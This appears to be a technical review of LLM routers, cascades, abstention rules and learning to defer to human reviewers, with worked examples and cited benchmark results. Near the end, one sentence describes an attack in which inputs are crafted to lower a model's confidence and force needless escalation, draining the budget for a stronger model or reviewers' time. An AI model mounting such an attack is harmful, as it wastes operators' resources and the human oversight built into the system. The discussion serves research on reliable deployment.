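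In both kinds of collapse, the router has learned which model is usually best but little about the request. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) finds a milder form in 12 routers, which picked the best overall model far more often than the results justified. Questions that only a few models could answer were a minority, but they accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap between these routers and perfect routing. *LLMRouterBench* reports that when only one model has the right answer, routers often fail to choose that model. A judgement about competence would be most valuable for these requests.

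### Unfamiliar requests

A router that recognises kinds of question has a problem when a new kind arrives. To study this, Torti and colleagues removed one family of questions at a time, such as school mathematics problems, trained the router on the rest and tested it on the missing family.

The researchers looked most closely at nearest neighbours, a method that uses the 100 training questions most similar to the new one. On RouterBench, about 96% of these normally belonged to the same family as the new question. After the researchers removed that family, an average of 78% of the neighbours came from a single other family. That family usually had a similar topic or format, but it was rarely the one whose results best predicted which model to use. For example, a mathematics problem might resemble a science question in its wording but need a different model.

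The researchers then replaced the text encoder with the internal activity of a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it processes the question. They also tried Family Adaptation, which blends the average results of several families. The table shows accuracy minus λ times cost, averaged over 13 values of λ. SPROUT is a second collection of questions, with 13 models.

| Method | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
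| Best single model for each λ | 0.662 | 0.758 |
| Nearest neighbours, text encoder | 0.662 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbours, internal activity | 0.701 | 0.773 |
| Family Adaptation, internal activity | 0.716 | 0.777 |

Using internal activity helped, which fits the evidence that probes can find information about difficulty that the wording does not show. But when cost did not count (λ = 0), no router beat the best single model on the unfamiliar families. The gains in the table therefore come from a better balance of accuracy and cost.

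When Garg and Sagtani gave medical exam questions to a router trained on general instructions, it kept choosing the smallest of its four models. The system got about 39% of the questions right, though the largest model could answer 83%. The loss was smaller in *VL-RouterBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, where one router's overall score fell from 73.3 on familiar question sets to 68.9 on three new ones.

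*Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a router that beat the largest model on three unfamiliar tasks, with an average score of 66.1 compared with 64.5. Two older routers scored only 44.6 and 52.5. The new router was slightly worse than the largest model on two of the three tasks, and its lead came from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions similar to a training set on which the router had also beaten the largest model by a wide margin. The largest model may also not have been the best single model for these tasks.

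Varied training data seems to help a router more than a more elaborate design does. *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that sends a question to GPT-5 if a probe predicts that Llama 3.1 8B will get it wrong. Adding hidden layers to the probe made almost no difference. Learning a weight for each of Llama's layers, instead of averaging them equally, raised the average AUROC only from 0.680 to 0.687. The next table shows the effect of the training data on three new sets of questions.

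| Test questions | Trained on general instructions | Mathematics added | Mathematics and exam questions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions (Magpie) | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

Each improvement came mostly from adding training questions of the same kind as the test. Training on mathematics helped a lot on mathematics questions and very little on exam questions. Broad training data may therefore help mainly by leaving fewer unfamiliar requests, which is useful in practice but does not show that the router can judge a new kind of task.

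### When no model is suitable

A router compares models, so it can rank them correctly without detecting that none can do the task. If it predicts success rates of 3%, 2% and 1%, it still ranks the first model top. If λ, the weight on cost, is high enough, the router picks the cheapest of the three, and the user probably gets a confident wrong answer.

The abstention rule suggests how to add a "no suitable model" option. If a wrong answer costs k points and declining is worth v points, the router should use a model m only if

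p_m − k(1 − p_m) − λc_m > v

where p_m is the model's chance of success and c_m is its cost. If no model passes, the router declines. The ranking scores that many routers use are not enough for this, because the rule needs calibrated probabilities.

A router's refusal can mean either that no single model is likely to succeed or that the task is beyond every model. Suppose each of eight models has a 40% chance of success. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 98%, but if they all fail on the same tasks, it is only 40%. To tell the user that a task is beyond every model, a router therefore needs an estimate of how often the models fail together, which can't be worked out from their separate probabilities.

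The threshold for declining may also depend on how many models or services there are to choose from. Suppose each specialist service has a 2% chance of looking like a good match for an irrelevant request by accident. With three specialists, there is a 6% chance that at least one does, and with 14 it is 25%. Srun, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, built a router for this situation. It measures how far the top specialist's score lies above the median score, and sends the request to a general service unless the gap exceeds

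T(K) = c₀ + c₁ ln K

where K is the number of specialists. They estimated the two constants from 100 irrelevant requests, using three to eight specialists at a time. One version made the right choice for 97.5% of requests with three specialists and 81.4% with 14. This method checks whether a request matches a specialist's description, though, and an impossible problem in abstract algebra would still match the algebra specialist perfectly.

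To learn which tasks are beyond every model, a router needs examples of them, and these are easy to mislabel. For 17% of requests, Garg and Sagtani's marking system rated none of the four Gemma models' answers as good. But a length limit had cut off 65% of the answers on one set of exam questions, and the marker often gave low scores to answers that had chosen the right option. DeepSeek-V3, a model from another company, solved 47% of a sample of the questions from that set that had been labelled unsolvable. The label therefore depends partly on how answers are marked, and it can become outdated whenever someone adds a model.

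In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) built a router that can decline requests. It chooses among eight models each time an agent needs to call a tool. A small language model estimates each candidate's chance of making the right call, and the researchers calibrate these estimates on past results. A formula then combines the eight probabilities into an estimate of the chance that every model will fail. If that chance is too high, the router returns the request to the agent, which can ask the user for clarification or try the most expensive model anyway.

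In the main test, 14.3% of the requests were too hard for all eight models. The router declined 57% of these and 1% of the rest, so about nine in ten of its refusals were justified. It also made the right tool call slightly more often than the best single model (78.3% compared with 75.6%) at 59% lower cost. This is good evidence that a router can learn to recognise requests that none of its models can handle, at least when they resemble the ones it was trained on.

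The router's ability to decline did not carry over to Glaive, a collection of requests kept out of training. The router still saved money there, but it declined only 2.8% of the requests that every model failed. Agarwal and colleagues recommend recalibrating the option to decline on a small labelled sample of each new workload. A company with one steady kind of work could do that fairly easily, but a general assistant has no single workload to sample.

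## Cascades and handing work to a person

Unlike a router, a cascade can judge a task by how a cheap model's first attempt went. It works as a loop:

1. A model attempts the task.
2. A check scores the attempt. The score can be the model's confidence or the result of an outside test, such as running the program it wrote.
3. If the score reaches a threshold, the system returns the answer. Otherwise it escalates the task to a person or to a stronger model, and with another model the loop starts again.

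Suppose a cascade of two models receives 1,000 tasks, and the first model gets 700 right. The check flags 60% of the failures and 20% of the successes. The second model fixes half of the flagged failures and gets 95% of the flagged successes right again.

| First attempt | Tasks | Not flagged | Flagged | Right after escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 700 | 560 | 140 | 133 |
| Wrong | 300 | 120 | 180 | 90 |

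The cascade gets 560 + 133 + 90 = 783 tasks right, which is 83 more than the first model gets alone. The 120 errors that the check missed never reach the second model. A perfect check would flag the 300 failures and nothing else, and the second model would fix 150 of them, for a total of 850.

Running the second model on every task would give 815 right answers, if it did equally well on the unflagged ones. The cascade gets fewer right but runs the second model on only 32% of the tasks. Escalating a random 32% would give about 737, so the check accounts for 46 of the 83 extra right answers. The result also depends heavily on how many flagged failures the second model fixes. If it fixed only a tenth of them, the total would drop to 711.

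### When low confidence is enough

Most cascades escalate whenever the first model's confidence is low, without estimating whether the second model would do better. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out when this simple rule is good enough. They prove that the best rule for two models is to escalate a task x if

p₂(x) − p₁(x) > c

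where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' chances of being right and c is the cost of running the second model, expressed in accuracy. Low confidence works equally well if the tasks that the first model is least likely to get right are also those where the second model has the largest advantage. This is the case if the second model is equally reliable on every task.

Jitkrittum and colleagues describe three situations in which the simple rule of escalating when the first model's confidence is low can fail. First, the second model may be a specialist. Suppose the first model gets 50% of law questions and 70% of programming questions right, while the second gets 40% and 95%. The rule would escalate the law questions first and lose ten points on them, although escalating the programming questions would gain 25. Second, the rule wastes money on questions whose official answers are unreliable, because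 both models do badly on them. Third, a change in the kind of task can make the first model's confidence misleading.

Their remedy is to train a small extra model on past results to predict the difference between the two models' accuracy. Later results with language models suggest that this often adds little. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, compared scores trained this way with scores computed directly from token probabilities. On three of five benchmarks, the best trained score gave cascades 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points more accuracy than the best untrained one, and on the other two it gave slightly less.

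### Why a third model adds little

Bouchard mainly wanted to know how many models a cascade should have. The pool contained eight models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, and the benchmarks covered exam questions, trivia, mathematics, short factual questions and programming. For each of 500 budgets, Bouchard chose the models and thresholds that did best on half the questions, then measured their accuracy on the other half.

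Cascades of two models were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate on average than the best single model at the same cost. Allowing three, four or five models did not improve on two in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest average gain was 0.43 points. A longer cascade has more thresholds, which makes it easier to fit them to chance patterns. But even when Bouchard chose and tested the settings on the same questions, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget on four of the five benchmarks.

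A more important reason is that a model's confidence partly reflects how hard the question is for every model. Bouchard derives a formula for the advantage of escalating by score over escalating at random, averaged over all escalation rates. For two models it is

a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − ½)

where a₁ and a₂ are the models' accuracies. AUROC₁ measures how well the first model's score separates its own right answers from its wrong ones, and AUROC₂ measures how well the same score separates the second model's. Suppose the models are right 70% and 85% of the time, and AUROC₁ is 0.8. If AUROC₂ is 0.6, the advantage is 5.0 points. If AUROC₂ is also 0.8, the advantage is only 2.5 points, because many of the questions that the cascade escalates are ones the second model gets wrong too.

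To test this explanation, Bouchard simulated confidence scores with an AUROC of 0.9, compared with 0.63 to 0.80 for the real ones. When the simulated scores reflected only whether the current model was right, adding a third model gained 0.4 to 1.1 points on four benchmarks. When they also reflected how hard the question was for all the models, the gain disappeared, even though the AUROC was still 0.9. A probe that mostly recognises hard questions may therefore be less useful for deciding when to escalate than its AUROC suggests.

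The study left out repeated sampling and other scores that require extra model calls, and its results come from a single pool of models.

### When both models make the same mistake

A second model is most useful if its mistakes differ from the first model's. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested a pairing that seemed likely to meet this condition. The models rated texts against written criteria, such as the grammar of a learner's essay. The first was a "decision model", a specialised classifier that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The fallback was a language model that reasons before it answers.

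A September 2026 test compared a decision model called Jev with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 ratings for which human judgements existed. A second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, was added in October. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models, but they were significantly more accurate than either one in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

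The researchers then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of graded ratings, 84 in all. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these cases, and 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have. For the Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 95% of Jev's confident errors, so paying more for the fallback did not solve the problem.

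A cascade keeps confident errors because it does not escalate confident answers. Even with thresholds chosen on the test data, no cascade that started with Jev and fell back on the cheaper language models beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. But in the main test, cascades starting with Jev matched the best language model for less than half its cost on seven of the nine sets of ratings.

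Escalation can lower accuracy if the second model is weaker on the cases it receives. On the learner essays, Gemini gave the right rating in 9% of the cases the Decider got wrong and 53% of the cases the Decider got right. If these rates held for every group of essays, sending a group to Gemini would raise accuracy only if the Decider had rated more than 83% of the essays in it wrongly.

Some of the shared errors may not be errors. On sets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on cases where the raters disagreed. The raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. But the models also repeated errors where the raters were unanimous, so disputed labels probably don't explain all of the shared errors.

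### Limiting the errors of a whole cascade

Each stage of a cascade can let wrong answers through, so limiting the total error rate requires considering all the stages together. *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) does this for multiple-choice questions. Each model answers the question 16 times, and the system keeps every option the model chose often enough. If only one option remains, the system accepts it; otherwise, it escalates the question.

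Suppose the first model chooses A ten times, B four times, and C and D once each. If the cascade keeps only options with at least half of the answers, only A remains and the cascade accepts it. If it keeps options with at least a fifth, both A and B remain and the question goes to the next model.

Calibration questions determine the cut-off, which must be low enough that the right option is dropped at most a share α of the time. With 200 calibration questions and α = 10%, the cut-off must keep the right option for at least 181 of them. With a lower α, the cascade therefore keeps more options and escalates more questions. With K models, the chance that the cascade accepts a wrong answer is at most Kα, so a user who wants a 5% limit with two models sets α to 2.5%. As with other conformal methods, this guarantee holds only if new questions resemble the calibration questions.

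The expected cost of a cascade is c₁ + c₂ × (share escalated), where c₁ is the cost of the small model and c₂ is the cost of the large one. Dou and colleagues assume costs of 1 and 2.7. If the small model's answer is accepted 80% of the time, the average cost is 1.54, which is 43% less than always using the large model. The cascade saves money only if it accepts more than c₁/c₂ of the small model's answers, which is 37% at these costs.

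With two Llama models and α = 10%, the cascade accepted 96% of the small model's answers on an easy reading test, 31% on MMLU (a broad set of exam questions), and none on the harder MMLU-Pro. On MMLU, it cost slightly more than the large model alone (2.86 compared with 2.70) and was barely more accurate (75.1% compared with 74.8%).

Dou and colleagues' method was more accurate than the best simple threshold in 49 of the 72 combinations of model family and question set they tested. This result is weaker than it seems, because they picked each method's best setting on the test questions and tried 15 settings of their own method but 12 of the others. The guaranteed error limit also does not apply when several options remain after the last model, in which case the cascade returns the most frequent one.

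*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each stage its own error budget, measured as a share of all tasks. If a stage accepts 10 of 100 tasks and gets two wrong, it fails on 20% of the tasks it accepts but adds only two percentage points to the system's error rate. The stages' contributions add up to the system's total error rate because at most one stage accepts each task.

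The method divides the total budget α among the stages and fixes the thresholds. It then runs the cascade on n fresh tasks and counts the wrong answers that each stage accepts. A stage passes if (wrong answers + 1)/(n + 1), the same quantity as in conformal risk control, is within its share of the budget. The company uses the cascade only if every stage passes. If one fails, the company knows which one to fix. If a total budget of 1% were divided equally among three stages, each stage would need at least 299 fresh tasks to pass, even if it accepted no wrong answers.

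Sun and colleagues report their main results at a much looser limit of 45%. The lowest limit their method could certify was between 30% and 40%, depending on the questions. Their cascade ran Llama 3.2 3B, then GLM-4 9B, then Qwen3 14B. The table compares this cascade with GLM-4 9B alone and gives costs relative to a three-model cascade without certification.

| Questions | Accuracy, certified cascade | Accuracy, middle model alone | Cost, certified cascade | Cost, middle model alone |
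|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 83.3% | 85.0% | 1.29 | 1.10 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.3% | 86.7% | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 65.0% | 69.3% | 1.11 | 1.07 |

The middle model alone was more accurate and cheaper than the cascade on all three sets. The weakest model answered first, and the thresholds let too many of its errors through. A guarantee that limits a cascade's errors does not show that the cascade is worth using.

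The MMLU results also suggest that the fresh tasks and the test tasks differed. The three stages' contributions on the fresh tasks add up to 41%, but the same cascade got only 17% of the 300 test questions wrong, and a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. The test questions were probably easier, which is harmless here, but harder ones could have pushed the cascade past the limit.

### Deferring to a person

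Deciding whether to hand a task to a person requires comparing how well the model and the person would do it, just as when handing it to a second model. A confidence threshold considers only the first model, so it can hand over cases that the person would get wrong even more often. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. A threshold would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, it would be better to let the model decide.

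Earlier methods charged a model a fixed penalty for each case it passed on, as if the person were equally reliable on every case. Madras and colleagues replaced the penalty with the person's own error and called the result learning to defer. The system learns to minimise

Σ [(1 − sᵢ) × (model's loss on case i) + sᵢ × (person's loss on case i)]

where sᵢ is 1 if the system passes case i to the person and 0 if the model decides.

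Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that the most accurate system defers whenever the person's chance of being right is at least as high as the model's. They train a classifier to do this by adding "defer" to its list of labels. For each past case, the training data contain the input, the right label and the person's decision. The loss for one case is

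−log q(right label) − m × log q(defer)

where q is the probability that the classifier gives to a label, and m is 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. With enough data and a flexible enough classifier, minimising this loss produces the best rule. For example, if the most likely label has a 60% chance of being right and the person has an 80% chance, the classifier learns to give that label a probability of 0.6/1.8, or 0.33, and "defer" a probability of 0.8/1.8, or 0.44. It therefore defers.

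A simpler method estimates the model's and the person's chances of being right separately and compares them. Mozannar and Sontag point out that a model trained this way cannot adapt to the person's strengths. Suppose an expert is always right on the larger of two groups of cases. A simple classifier trained on both groups may do badly on both, whereas one trained together with the deferral rule can concentrate on the smaller group and leave the rest to the expert. A company that rents a large language model usually cannot retrain it to suit its own reviewers, so it would probably have to use the simpler method.

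Both methods require a record of what people decided on cases with known answers. As with the coin described earlier, estimating a reviewer's accuracy to within five percentage points takes hundreds of decisions for each kind of case. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, whose mistakes tend to follow common patterns. Their experiments used simulated decision-makers because real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate.

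The person may also have information the model lacks, such as the result of an extra medical test, and the system has to predict when that information will help. Later work covers teams of people with different skills. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes several such extensions. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a method that handles missing expert decisions and controls how much work each expert gets.

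### Reviewers' time and false alarms

In the example at the start, the second stage receives 320 tasks. If a person does that stage and spends ten minutes on each task, the work takes 53 hours, including 23 hours on tasks that the first model had already done correctly.

The share of false alarms rises as the first model improves. The next table assumes 1,000 tasks and a check that still flags 60% of failures and 20% of successes.

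| First model's success rate | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Tasks reviewed per failure found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 180 | 140 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 30 | 190 | 7.3 |
| 99% | 6 | 198 | 34 |

At a success rate of 99%, the reviewer examines 204 tasks to find six failures, and the check still misses four. A reviewer who finds so few may well start approving answers without reading them closely, and would then be less accurate than the deferral rule assumes.

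The cost c in the rule from Jitkrittum and colleagues can include the reviewer's time. If a review costs $10 and a wrong answer costs $200, c is 0.05, so a review is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than five percentage points. A team that can review only a fixed number of tasks should choose those with the largest expected gain, which has the same effect as raising c until the workload fits.

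Attackers can also trigger needless escalation with inputs crafted to lower the first model's confidence, as Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *Forced Deferral*. This would use up the budget for the stronger model or, if the next stage is a person, the reviewers' time.

### Escalation in practice

Breast cancer screening provides some of the best evidence on outcomes. Sweden's MASAI trial, whose main screening results appeared in 2025, enrolled more than 100,000 women. In one group, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk, and two radiologists read those with the highest scores while one read the rest. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. Radiologists in the software group had 44% less reading work and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the comparison group. The rate of false alarms was almost the same in both groups.

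The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, and this help may explain more of the extra cancers found than the way the software divided the work. At least one person still read every mammogram, and the score estimated the risk of cancer, not the chance that the software was wrong. The trial therefore shows that software can direct experts' attention well in a narrow job, but it did not test whether a system can detect its own errors.

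Coding agents escalate by stopping to ask the user a question. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The software company Cosmic, citing the study, reports that Claude Code asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%.

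Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for stopping. The five most common were:

- to offer a choice between approaches (35%)
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%)
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%)
- to request missing passwords or access (12%)
- to get approval before acting (11%)

Anthropic takes the rise in questions as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Another, simpler explanation is that complex tasks involve more choices and more missing details, so an agent would ask more questions about them even if it could not judge its own skill. None of the five reasons is that the task might be too hard for the agent. A better test would compare how often the agent fails when it asks and when it does not, but the study does not report this.

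New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Their most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), so the agent had often continued when it needed help.

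In Anthropic's data on other companies' agents, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. People therefore check a smaller share of the work on the tasks where an agent is most likely to fail, and they rely more on the agent to stop when it should.
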